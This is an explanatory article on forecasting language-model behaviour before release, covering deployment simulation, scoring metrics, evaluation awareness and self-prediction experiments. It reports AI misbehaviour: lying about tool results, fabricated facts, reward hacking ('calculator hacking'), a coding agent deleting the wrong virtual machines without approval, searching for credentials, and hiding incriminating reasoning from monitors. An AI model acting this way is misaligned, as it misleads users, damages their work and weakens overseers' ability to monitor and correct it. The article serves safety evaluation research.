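# Forecasting AI Model Behaviour by Self-Simulation and by Statistical Prediction

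## What is forecast and how a forecast is scored

Forecasting a language model's behaviour means estimating what the model will do in situations where nobody has yet observed it. A language model, the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, takes in text and produces more text, and recent versions also operate tools such as a web browser. Its behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by developers, so developers have to test a new model to find out what it does. No set of tests covers everything that millions of users will ask, so developers use forecasts for the situations they haven't tested. Forecasting methods range from running the new model on old conversations to asking the model what it would do.

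Before releasing a model, a developer may want to forecast how often it will mislead users about its tools, for instance by citing a search result that the search never returned. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al., 2026) reports such a forecast for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, released in March 2026. The previous model, GPT-5.2, had misstated or invented tool results in 65.0 of every 100,000 responses. The team forecast a rate of 198.2 per 100,000 for GPT-5.4, and the rate in real use was 206.8. They froze the forecast after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes, so it was blind but not strictly pre-release.

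### Why behaviour is a probability

A model's weights are the billions of numbers learned in training, and they stay fixed while people use the model. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). A sampler converts the scores into probabilities, picks one token at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. The sampler divides the scores by the temperature before converting them, so a low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and at temperature 0 the sampler always picks the most probable token.

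Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0, which in theory should produce the same answer every time. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports sending an open model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 of them put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 in "New York City". The answers differ because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chips add up rounded numbers. The resulting rounding differences can change which token is chosen when two are almost equally likely. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces similar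 differences to the number and version of the chips, and finds them worst in models that reason at length before answering, since a small early difference can change all the reasoning that follows.

A forecaster who knows a model perfectly can still get a single response wrong, because responses are sampled randomly. If the model lies in 30% of its responses to a query, the best guess for the next response is "no lie", which will be wrong 30% of the time. Studying the model more closely won't reduce this error. But the forecaster can accurately predict the number of lies in 1,000 responses, which will almost always fall between about 270 and 330.

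### What the forecast is about

The narrowest target is a property of one answer, and a forecast of it is either right or wrong. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models whether they would complete a number sequence with an even or an odd number. They then gave the same model the sequence itself, in a separate conversation at temperature 0, and checked whether its answer matched the forecast. They asked for a property rather than the full answer because a model asked "what would you say to this?" can ignore the hypothetical and simply respond to the prompt.

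A behaviour rate is the share of a model's responses in a defined kind of situation that show a given behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compares forecasts of such rates across nine tests. In the sycophancy test, a model answers multiple-choice exam questions, a user then insists on a different option, and the researchers count how often the model abandons a correct answer. They calculate the rate separately for each exam subject, such as astronomy or law, so a forecaster has to predict one rate per subject. Some rates depend on more than the model's own behaviour. To forecast its share of correct answers in astronomy, for example, a model would have to predict its answers and judge whether they are correct.

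Prevalence in real use is the rate over everything that users actually bring to the model. It mixes the behaviour rates of all kinds of situation, each weighted by how often the situation arises:

prevalence = Σ (share of use made up by situation *s*) × (behaviour rate in *s*)

If a model invents a result in 20% of the cases where its search comes back empty, and such cases make up 1% of its use, they alone contribute 200 invented results per 100,000 responses. A forecaster who knows the 20% rate exactly can still predict only half the true prevalence if the share of empty searches doubles to 2%.

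The two kinds of rate can differ several hundredfold. OpenAI keeps a set of prompts chosen because earlier models had handled them badly. Williams and colleagues report that GPT-5.4 gave disallowed harassing content on 21% of the harassment prompts in that set. For ordinary traffic, OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, estimated a rate of about 0.047%, and the team later measured 0.063%. OpenAI warns in the system card that error rates on the difficult prompts do not represent average use.

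### Routes to a forecast and the access they need

The most direct way to forecast a model's behaviour is to run a copy of that model, called the target model, on a situation and record what it does. This requires either the model's weights or an interface through which the developer runs them on request. It also requires situations to run the model on, which are scarce when the forecast is of prevalence. Real conversation logs are private, so a developer can replay them, but an outside auditor has to use public collections of chats. Before release, the auditor usually lacks access to the model as well.

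Self-prediction means asking a model what it would do in a situation without first putting it in that situation. It requires only an interface that returns text. This makes it appealing for long tasks with many tool calls, which are expensive to stage, and for situations that nobody wants to stage. Binder and colleagues used 30,000 examples to train their models to predict their own behaviour, which also requires access to a training service and a record of what the model did.

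Statistical prediction uses records of model behaviour and does not have to query the target model. One version trains an assessor, a separate statistical model that learns to predict from a task's features whether the target model will succeed or show some behaviour. The assessor needs the target model's past outputs but no access to its internals. Another version uses only the records of other models, so it can forecast the behaviour of a model that the forecaster has never been able to query.

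Access also affects what a good score shows. Chan (2024), in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, proposed tests in which a developer must predict the results of evaluations that it may read about but not run. Running the evaluations would give more accurate results, but it would not show whether the developer understands the model well enough to anticipate its behaviour in conditions that no evaluation reproduces. Chan concedes that a developer in doubt may do better to skip the predictions and run a wider range of tests. For a release decision, that seems right to the extent that the developer can stage realistic tests, but more testing does not help with conditions it cannot stage.

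### The scores

Accuracy is the share of forecasts that turn out correct. It suits yes-or-no targets but is nearly useless for rare behaviours, because a forecaster can score highly by always predicting that the behaviour won't occur. For example, "This response will not lie about tools" was correct for 99.8% of GPT-5.4's responses. A related measure, directional accuracy, is the share of forecasts that correctly predict whether a behaviour will become more or less common than it was in the previous model.

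Other measures apply when the forecast is a rate. The Pearson correlation divides the covariance of the forecast and true rates by the product of their standard deviations. It runs from −1 to 1 and is high when the forecasts rise and fall with the true rates, even if every forecast is too high or too low. Mean absolute error is the average absolute difference between the forecast and true rates. Signed bias is the average of the forecast rate minus the true rate, so a negative value means the forecasts are too low on average. Symmetric multiplicative error is the larger of the forecast and true rates divided by the smaller.

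These measures can give opposite results. Suppose the true rates in three kinds of situation are 10%, 20% and 40%. Forecaster A predicts 1%, 2% and 4%. Forecaster B predicts 23.3%, the average of the true rates, for all three.

| | True rate | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation 1 | 10% | 1% | 23.3% |
| Situation 2 | 20% | 2% | 23.3% |
| Situation 3 | 40% | 4% | 23.3% |
| Correlation | | 1.00 | undefined, scored as 0 |
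| Mean absolute error | | 21 points | 11.1 points |
| Signed bias | | −21 points | 0 |
| Symmetric multiplicative error | | 10× in each | 1.2× to 2.3× |

A's forecasts correlate perfectly with the observed rates but understate them by 21 percentage points on average. They are useful for deciding where to put extra safeguards because they rank the situations correctly, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether the model is safe to release. B is closer on average, though not in situation 1, but its forecast is the same for every situation, so it doesn't show where the behaviour is more common. Blandfort and Pawar use correlation as their main score and give constant forecasts like B's a zero.

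Mean absolute error is not informative for behaviours that occur only a few times in 100,000 responses. Even a forecast of zero for lying about tools would have missed by only 0.2 percentage points. The ratio between the forecast and true rates is a better measure. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the example of a true rate of 10 in 100,000, for which forecasts of 15 and 6.67 are both off by a factor of 1.5. The forecast for lying about tools was off by a factor of 1.04. A ratio doesn't work when a count is zero, so Williams and colleagues add half an occurrence to each count and one response to each total before dividing.

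A multiplicative error treats overestimates and underestimates alike, which is questionable for safety. Chan points out that underestimating a model's dangerous capabilities may do more harm than overestimating them, because a developer who underestimates them may release something harmful. He adds that a regulator can't simply penalize underestimates more heavily, because developers would learn to overstate everything. Readers therefore also need the signed bias, which shows whether forecasts tend to be too high or too low.

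Williams and colleagues used the binomial negative log-likelihood for their formal tests. If a behaviour appears in *K* of *N* responses and the forecast was *p*, the score per response is −[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*. Lower is better, and the score measures how surprising the observed count would be if the forecast were true. For rare behaviours, a miss by a given factor raises the score in proportion to how common the behaviour is. The forecast for fabricated facts (statements that the model's own reasoning had marked as untrue) was too low by 2.5×, at a true rate of 322 per 100,000. The forecast for extremist content was too low by 3.5×, at a true rate of 4.6 per 100,000. The miss on fabricated facts raises the score about forty times as much. An average of such scores over many behaviours therefore mostly reflects the common ones, and it doesn't account for how severe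 each behaviour is.

### How good a score could be

Measured rates are noisy. If a model changes its answer under pushback 30% of the time and researchers test it on 20 questions, the measured rate will typically be about 10 points above or below 30%. Even a forecaster who knew every true rate would therefore score a correlation below 1. The noise ceiling is the highest score that such a forecaster could reach.

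Blandfort and Pawar use simulation to estimate the ceiling, the highest score that noise in the measurements allows. They take each measured rate and its number of samples, generate pairs of artificial measurements with the same amount of random variation, and correlate the two sets. That correlation is the reliability of the measurement, and the ceiling is its square root. The square root is needed because both measurements in a pair are noisy, whereas a perfect forecast has no noise of its own. With a reliability of 0.64, the ceiling is 0.8, and a forecaster who scores 0.4 has reached half of it. Blandfort and Pawar exclude any combination of model and test whose reliability is below 0.5 or whose rate never varies. GPT-5.5, for example, took no harmful action in any of the 24 versions of a scenario about blackmail, leaks and letting someone die, so there was no ordering to predict.

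The same caution applies to prevalence. In a sample of 200,000 responses, chance alone moves a rate near 200 per 100,000 by about 10 either way, so the gap between 198.2 and 206.8 is not evidence of a fault in the forecast. The sample may contain too few examples of much rarer behaviours to measure them, and OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

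### What a forecast has to beat

A forecast's score means little without a simple baseline to compare it with. For a property of a single answer, the baseline is to always predict the most common value of that property. If a model completes number sequences with an even number 80% of the time, always predicting "even" is 80% accurate without using the sequence at all. Binder and colleagues count self-prediction as a failure if it does no better than this baseline.

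A prevalence forecast should be compared with a simple baseline, the previous model's rate. For lying about tools, this baseline was off by a factor of 3.2, at 65.0 against a true rate of 206.8. But successive models often behave alike, and then the baseline is hard to beat. GPT-5.2 presented uncertain information as certain in 244.0 of 100,000 responses and GPT-5.4 in 246.8, while the forecast was 339.0. A forecast can correlate highly with outcomes and still be little better than the baseline. Across the 20 behaviours that Williams and colleagues list for GPT-5.4, a calculation from their published rates gives a correlation between forecast and outcome of about 0.88 on a logarithmic scale. Repeating GPT-5.2's rates unchanged gives about 0.87. The behaviours range from 2 to 322 occurrences per 100,000, so knowing which ones are common is enough to produce most of that correlation. Behaviours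 whose rates changed are a better test of the forecaster's skill.

The cross-model mean is the average rate measured for other models in the same situation, used as a forecast for the target model. It requires records of those models on exactly the same test, but it does not require running the target. Blandfort and Pawar exclude other versions of the target's weights from the mean, since a model with its reasoning mode off provides little independent evidence about the same model with it on. They use the mean to separate what models have in common from what is specific to one model, rather than as a minimum score that self-prediction must beat. Where the mean already predicts a model almost up to the noise ceiling, the model's knowledge of itself can improve the forecast very little.

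## Running a copy of the model on realistic situations

The previous model's rate and the cross-model mean both use other models to forecast the target model's behaviour. A developer who can run a copy of the target can measure the behaviour rate in a sample of situations and use that as the forecast. If the copy matches the deployed system and the situations match real use, the only error left is sampling error.

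If a behaviour occurs in 10 of every 100,000 responses and the developer generates 300,000, the expected count is 30. The actual count typically differs from this by about √30, or 5.5, which is a relative error of about 18%, so the measured rate will usually fall between 8 and 12 per 100,000. In general, the relative error is about 1/√*K*, where *K* is the number of cases found, so halving it takes four times as many responses. At a true rate of 1 per 100,000, the same sample contains about three cases and the relative error is 58%. Generating more responses reduces this error but doesn't correct for differences between the copy and the deployed system.

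### What the copy has to share with the deployed system

The copy needs the same weights and sampling settings as the original. For models that reason before answering, these settings include the reasoning effort, which controls how long the model reasons. The simulations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) use a mix of reasoning efforts representative of real use.

The copy also has to receive the same text as the deployed model, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the earlier messages in the conversation and the descriptions of the available tools. Developers edit system prompts while a model is in service, so a copy that was once accurate can become outdated. If the model can search the web, the copy's search tool has to return the results a real user's search would produce, including occasional failures.

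Differences in serving software can matter too. The rounding differences that Thinking Machines traced to batch size should mostly average out over many thousands of responses. But a difference in how the software assembles the prompt or handles a tool call can shift many responses in the same direction, and a larger sample won't remove that error.

Running a copy of the model does not test the whole product. The forecasts in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) cover the model without the other safeguards OpenAI places around it, so the company expects fewer violations in the actual product.

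### Deployment simulation in five steps

Williams and colleagues call their method deployment simulation. They run a candidate model, one that OpenAI is considering for release, on real conversations between users and an earlier model.

1. They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the earlier model. They keep each conversation up to and including the chosen message and discard the rest. What remains is called a conversation prefix.
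2. The candidate model generates the next response to each prefix, in an environment built to resemble the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the new responses for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The team adds any new kinds to its list and freezes a grader for each one. A grader is a prompt that tells another model how to label responses. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
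5. After release, the team runs the same graders on the new model's real conversations and compares the rates. It also checks whether the list missed any important kind of misbehaviour.

The first step samples messages at random, so each kind of situation appears about as often as it did in real use, and nobody has to list the situations or estimate how common they are. However, the method simulates only one response per conversation, so it leaves out how users would react to the new model. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the estimates.

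The data are about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, all from users who allow OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. About 700,000 are with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each are with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The team excluded business accounts, temporary chats, coding-agent sessions, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the rates describe only part of how people use these models.

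For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues forecast the rates of 20 behaviours. Eleven concern harmful or disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and the other nine mostly concern deceiving the user or avoiding work. The team registered its first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. The results below use the blind forecasts it filed on April 20, after making the simulation more realistic. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, long after those models' release.

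### How accurate the forecasts were

The team compared the forecasts with two baselines. One was the previous model's rate, and the other was based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", a set of difficult prompts from real conversations. If a new model fails on more of these prompts than its predecessor did, the second baseline forecast is that the behaviour will become more common in real use.

Williams and colleagues first tested whether each method could predict if misbehaviour would increase or decrease between the old model and the new one. For the simulation method, they compared how often each model misbehaved in simulation. In the 13 disallowed-content cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, simulation predicted the right direction 12 times (92%) and the challenging prompts did so 7 times (54%). The comparison is limited to disallowed content because the challenging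 prompts cover only that. With deception and the other behaviours included, simulation was right 84% of the time.

Part of the gap between 92% and 54% comes from extremism, which accounts for three of the challenging prompts' six misses. No model produced any extremist content on those prompts, so the baseline predicted no change. Without extremism, simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the prompts in 7. Only four of the 13 cases come from the blind GPT-5.4 forecast, and simulation was right on all four and the prompts on two. A developer can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, simulation was right 8 times and the prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing.

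Simulation can also forecast the rate itself. Across 60 forecasts (20 behaviours for each of three releases), the correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and OpenAI reports a median error of 1.5×. As with GPT-5.4 alone, much of that correlation comes from knowing which behaviours are common.

To estimate rates from the challenging prompts, Williams and colleagues fitted a line for each category that related earlier models' failures on the prompts to their real rates. Each line had only three points, one per earlier model. Simulation was closer to the real rate in six of nine categories. The average difference had a p-value of 0.047, meaning that a result at least this favourable would have a 4.7% probability if simulation had no real advantage. They do not treat this result as confirmatory, because they corrected an error in the baseline after seeing the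 outcomes.

Simulation was no better overall than using the previous model's rate as the forecast (p = 0.66). It was better for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. The table shows some of the successes and failures, with rates per 100,000 responses.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real | Forecast off by | Previous rate off by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
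| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04× | 3.2× |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
| Concealing uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 | 1.4× | 1.01× |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

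The simulation forecast was closer than the previous rate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose real rate changed by at least 1.5×, but for only 3 of the 9 whose rate changed less. This is partly because of how the groups are defined, since the previous rate is always off by at least 1.5× in the first group and by less in the second. Williams and colleagues also suspect that their simulation has a fixed bias, which would do the most harm to forecasts of behaviours whose rates hardly change.

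The overall result depends heavily on three behaviours. On the team's score, the binomial negative log-likelihood, simulation's gain on lying about tools almost exactly cancels its loss on fabricated facts, and calculator hacking then tips the average against simulation. Leaving out fabricated facts alone would reverse the result, and that category is hard to measure. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI suspects that removing personal details from conversations makes the grader flag some innocent responses as fabrications, and that this may affect one model more than another. The p-value of 0.66 therefore means only that this study couldn't establish an overall advantage over repeating the old rates, which doesn't make simulation useless.

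### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can miss because the simulated environment differs from the real product or because people's conversations change between models. Williams and colleagues separate these errors with one extra simulation. They run GPT-5.4 on prefixes from its own real conversations, which they can do only after release. If *r*(X→Y) is the rate when model X responds to prefixes from model Y's conversations, then

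forecast ÷ real rate = [*r*(5.4→5.2) ÷ *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) ÷ real rate]

The first bracket is the prefix error, which compares two simulations that use the same model and environment but different conversations. The second bracket is the environment error, which compares the simulated and real rates for the same model on the same kind of conversations. The two errors can cancel. If changed conversations double the forecast and a poor environment halves it, the forecast will look perfect.

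Most of the largest errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5×.

The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had run a search. The behaviour first appeared in GPT-5.1, and OpenAI classes it as reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how training rewards it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 per 100,000, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Since changed conversations can account for a factor of at most about 2.5, the environment must account for a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that most environment errors arose because they generated responses with different software from that used to serve real users. They have since fixed this, but they don't explain exactly how the software difference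 suppressed calculator hacking.

The simulation did better at detecting that this behaviour existed. It was the only new kind of misalignment the team knew of in ChatGPT traffic over the whole period, and the automated audit would have found it before GPT-5.1's release. This evidence comes from one fairly common behaviour, and the team found it in hindsight. For GPT-5.4, the audit of real conversations found nothing new. The team calculated that this rules out new kinds of misbehaviour at rates above about 3 per 100,000, if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times.

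Prefix errors were smaller, but the four models were released within eight months and people used them in similar ways. A new tool or a much more capable model could change what people ask for. Rates also drift during a single model's deployment. For the typical behaviour, they varied more within one deployment than between successive models, though changes to the system prompt may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues sampled prefixes from a long period and concluded that the most recent conversations would probably have been better.

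### Forecasts from public conversations

To see how much an outside auditor loses by using public conversations, Williams and colleagues repeated the simulations with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to have their chats published in exchange for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

The average error was 2.44× with WildChat and 1.75× with recent OpenAI conversations. Predictions made with WildChat were right about which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. They are accurate enough to give a rough idea of which problems are common, but would often be wrong about whether a new model is an improvement.

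These figures may also overstate how well the method works. WildChat consists of old ChatGPT conversations, so it may be a better substitute for OpenAI's traffic than for another company's. It contains little that resembles the work of today's coding agents.

### Forecasts in later system cards

OpenAI has continued to publish forecasts, but not comparable outcomes for ChatGPT. In the GPT-5.5 card, from April 2026, OpenAI estimated that 56 of every 100,000 responses would violate the harassment policy. It called the method experimental and warned that its biases were sometimes significant. In the GPT-5.6 card, from July, OpenAI stated that nobody could fairly check those forecasts because it had since changed the simulation too much. It promised to prioritise such checks in future.

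The harassment figures show the size of those changes. The July forecast for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, was 8.6 per 100,000. The simulations showed no significant difference in harassment between Sol and GPT-5.5, so most of the drop from 56 to 8.6 probably comes from changes in how OpenAI measured the rate.

For GPT-5.6, OpenAI simulated both the old and new models and reported the relative change. If the simulation misses a third of the harassment from both models, the relative change is still correct. The published GPT-5.4 results suggest that this method can help. On GPT-5.2's own conversations, simulation gave a harassment rate of 37.6 per 100,000, against a real rate of 56.0. Simulating GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.2's conversations gave 36.5. Applying that small relative drop to the real rate of 56.0 gives a forecast of 54.4, which is much closer than 36.5 to the actual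 outcome of 63.4. But the same correction would have made the forecast for sexual content worse, moving it from 92.1 to about 81 when the outcome was 110.2.

The GPT-5.6 comparison predicted two statistically significant changes in disallowed content. Sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of responses, and harmful mental-health responses would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a significance level of 0.1 and did not correct for the number of tests, so ten tests on behaviours that hadn't changed would produce about one false alarm.

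OpenAI also checked the environment by simulating GPT-5.5 on its own conversations. The median error was 1.2× for disallowed content and 1.5× for misaligned behaviour. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be noise, but several errors for misaligned behaviour were not. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol contained no calculator hacking. The earlier simulation badly underestimated that behaviour, so its absence here is reassuring only if the repaired environment can reproduce it.

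### Whether the model can tell that it is in a simulation

A forecast can also fail because the model recognizes a test and behaves differently. Williams and colleagues measured this recognition, called evaluation awareness, in three ways for GPT-5.2. They gave finished transcripts to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each was a test or real use. They searched the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test. They also looked for metagaming, any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

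| | Real conversations | Simulated conversations | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts classified as tests | 5.38% | 5.12% | 98.9% to 100% |
| Stated awareness of an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84% to 76% |

The figures for stated awareness in conventional tests cover only alignment tests. The conventional tests were easy to recognize, often from their format alone, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations that the classifier mistook for tests came from people trying out the model or doing schoolwork.

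Simulated conversations are much closer to real use, though stated awareness was 2.6 times as common in real conversations. These figures are averages over all traffic, most of which is harmless, so they don't show whether the model becomes suspicious in the rare conversations where misbehaviour would matter most.

The results for coding agents are less reassuring. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports simulations of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on real tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of the simulated tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original sessions was 0.76%, but those sessions came from a mixture of models, so the difference may not be due to simulation alone. Rates of metagaming were almost identical in real and simulated sessions. The similarity that GPT-5.2 showed in chat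 may not hold for newer models doing longer tasks, and none of these counts include awareness that a model doesn't write down.

### Simulating tools for coding agents

A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to edit files, run programs and contact other systems, and each result affects what it does next. Developers often can't recreate all of those systems, and connecting an untested model to the real ones could cause the damage they want to forecast.

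Williams and colleagues instead use a second language model to invent the tools' replies. It has four sources of help:

- the original session, so that it can return the same result for the same command and reproduce failures such as a lost connection
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it can run commands safely
- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

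The test used about 120,000 internal Codex sessions. A judge based on GPT-5.4 was given a real continuation and a simulated one, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulation 11.6% of the time without the extra help and 49.5% of the time with all four sources, close to the 50% expected from random guessing.

Even if a judge can't tell a simulated session from a real one, the target model may still behave differently in the two, so comparing behaviour rates is a more direct check. When OpenAI simulated GPT-5.4 on its own Codex sessions, the simulated rates of misaligned behaviour were barely within the margin of error of the real rates.

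The simulated continuation's win rate has since fallen to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for Astra. Both tests used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, so the fall may mean that the simulations became less realistic or that the judge became better at spotting them.

The forecasts cover actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, which OpenAI calls severity 3. Examples are deleting cloud data without approval or switching off a monitoring system. The simulations for the GPT-5.6 card indicated that Sol would take such actions more often than GPT-5.5. When OpenAI employees began using Sol, monitoring showed increases of similar size. In one case, a user asked Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking and deleted work on them. The comparison between the simulations and employees' use is the closest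 thing to a published check on a forecast for coding agents, but OpenAI gives no figures for comparing the two.

Across 54,218 simulated tasks, OpenAI counted 34 responses at severity 3 or above for Astra, compared with 73 for Sol. With counts of this size, chance would typically move the difference by about 10, so a gap of 39 is unlikely to be noise. The relative gap was slightly larger when OpenAI left out tasks in which either model showed signs of evaluation awareness. However, Astra searched for credentials more often than Sol. The sample includes only tasks whose files OpenAI could recover, and tasks that depend on systems it couldn't recover may carry different risks.

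### Graders that depend on the model's reasoning

All these rates depend on graders, and the graders for misaligned behaviour read the model's chain of thought. For example, a false claim counts as a fabricated fact only if the chain of thought reveals that the model invented it. If a later model invents facts without revealing this in its reasoning, the measured rate falls even though users are misled just as badly.

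Williams and colleagues tested how much the reasoning matters by hiding it from the graders in the WildChat simulations. The average error for misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, but the difference was not statistically significant. The size of the effect probably varies by category.

The problem has become more pressing with Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than earlier models to include incriminating information in its reasoning. Astra can also do more without writing any reasoning, and when told to evade monitoring it sometimes succeeds. Severe responses fell from 73 to 34, but part of that drop could be because the monitor missed more of them. For the true rates to be equal, OpenAI's monitor would have to catch Astra's severe actions less than half as often as Sol's. That seems unlikely for obvious damage such as deleted data, because the monitor also sees the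 model's actions, and OpenAI's tests indicate that these are often enough to reveal highly destructive behaviour. It is more plausible for subtler conduct, such as deliberately doing poor work.

New kinds of misbehaviour are also harder to grade. In tests for the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI removed one category of misbehaviour at a time from its monitor's instructions. The monitor still rated 95% of the severe cases at least moderate, but it rated fewer than half of them severe, the level that human reviewers mainly read.

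Checking a forecast after release does not expose these failures, because the team uses the same grader before and after. If the grader misses half of all fabrications in both the simulation and real use, the forecast will match the measured rate, but both will be half the true rate. Having people independently label a sample of real conversations would be one way to detect this. Graders from the target's own model family, which OpenAI uses, may also fail to recognize the same errors as the target.

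## Asking the model what it would do

Running a copy of the model means generating a response for every situation in the sample. Self-prediction instead asks the model what it would do, so its value depends on how often the model's answers are right. The debate over their accuracy goes back to experiments that Binder and colleagues published in October 2024, using GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta.

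### How researchers ask the question and check the answer

Like the test with number sequences, each test uses the same prompt twice. In one conversation, the model receives the prompt itself, such as a request to continue the sequence "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with another country. In a separate conversation, the model is asked what the second character of its response would be if someone gave it that prompt. If the model answered "Togo" in the first conversation, the correct forecast is "o". The model can't see one conversation while in the other, so it can't look up its earlier answer or choose an answer to match its forecast.

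Because the question is about a property of the response, the model can't answer correctly by continuing the sequence. For example, "Togo" is a wrong answer to a question about the second character. Other properties include whether the response starts with a vowel and whether the model would choose the option that makes more money.

The models also had to answer without writing any reasoning first. Otherwise, a model asked for the second letter of the next animal in a list could write "Lion" and then read off the "i". Binder and colleagues wanted the model to work out both the animal and the letter internally, which is harder.

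### Training a model to predict itself

Without special training, models were poor at predicting their own behaviour. Only GPT-4o did better than always giving the most common answer, and only slightly. Most models' forecasts matched their own behaviour no better than they matched other models' behaviour. An earlier test by Laine and colleagues was a little more encouraging. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), they found that Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 could predict their own outputs "somewhat well". But all the models they tested were only marginally better than chance at predicting which of two equally suitable rules they would follow.

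Binder and colleagues therefore trained the models for the task. They ran each model on a large set of prompts, recorded its answers and extracted the relevant property from each answer. They then fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on about 30,000 pairs of hypothetical questions and correct properties.

The training prompts came from six datasets: Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, lists of colours, science exam questions, and dilemmas about wealth and about power. The tests used six others, including lists of animals, unfinished stories and dilemmas about self-preservation. The properties to predict were the same in both, so a model had practised predicting the second character of its response, for example, but never when the prompt was a list of animals.

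After training, average accuracy on the held-out datasets rose from 32.6% to 49.4% for GPT-4o, from 26.4% to 48.5% for Llama, and from 16.3% to 37.3% for GPT-3.5. These averages combine yes-or-no questions with questions that have dozens of possible answers, so random guessing would average below 50%. GPT-4o's results vary widely between properties.

| Property of GPT-4o's answer | Accuracy before training | Accuracy after training |
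|---|---|---|
| Second character | 19.0% | 49.8% |
| Odd or even number | 40.4% | 60.7% |
| Starts with a vowel | 64.3% | 74.4% |
| Fits a described attitude, such as wealth-seeking | 78.0% | 86.8% |
| Is one of the options named in the question | 77.5% | 92.3% |

The scores before training understate what the models could do, because Binder and colleagues counted a refusal to predict as a wrong answer, and untrained models refused about half of the hypothetical questions. GPT-4o scored 40.4% on a task where always giving the more common of "odd" and "even" would be right at least half the time. Part of the improvement after training therefore probably comes from learning to answer at all. The trained models rarely refused, so comparisons between them don't have this problem.

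### Comparison with an outside model

Each model may have learned only the patterns in its training records, for example that Llama tends to continue lists of animals with the same few animals. Another model could learn those patterns from the same records. Binder and colleagues tested this with cross-prediction. They trained a second model on the first model's answers, using the same number and mix of examples, and asked both to predict the first model's behaviour on the held-out datasets.

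Llama predicted its own answers with 48.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o, the more capable model, predicted Llama's answers with 31.8% accuracy. GPT-4o predicted its own answers with 49.4% accuracy, while Llama predicted them with 36.6%. Since each model predicted its own answers more accurately than the other model did, a difference in general ability can't explain both results. GPT-3.5's advantage in predicting itself was only 0.8 percentage points.

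More data did not close the gap. In a separate analysis, GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at 35.2% after about 10,000 examples. The wording of the questions may also have been a problem, because "you" referred to a different model from the one answering. When Binder and colleagues replaced "you" with "another model", GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting GPT-4 rose from 34.9% to 35.7%, still below the 48.6% that GPT-4 achieved in predicting itself.

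For these short answers, a trained target model predicted its own behaviour better than another language model with the same records did. Researchers still disagree about whether this advantage shows that a model has access to facts about itself that outsiders lack.

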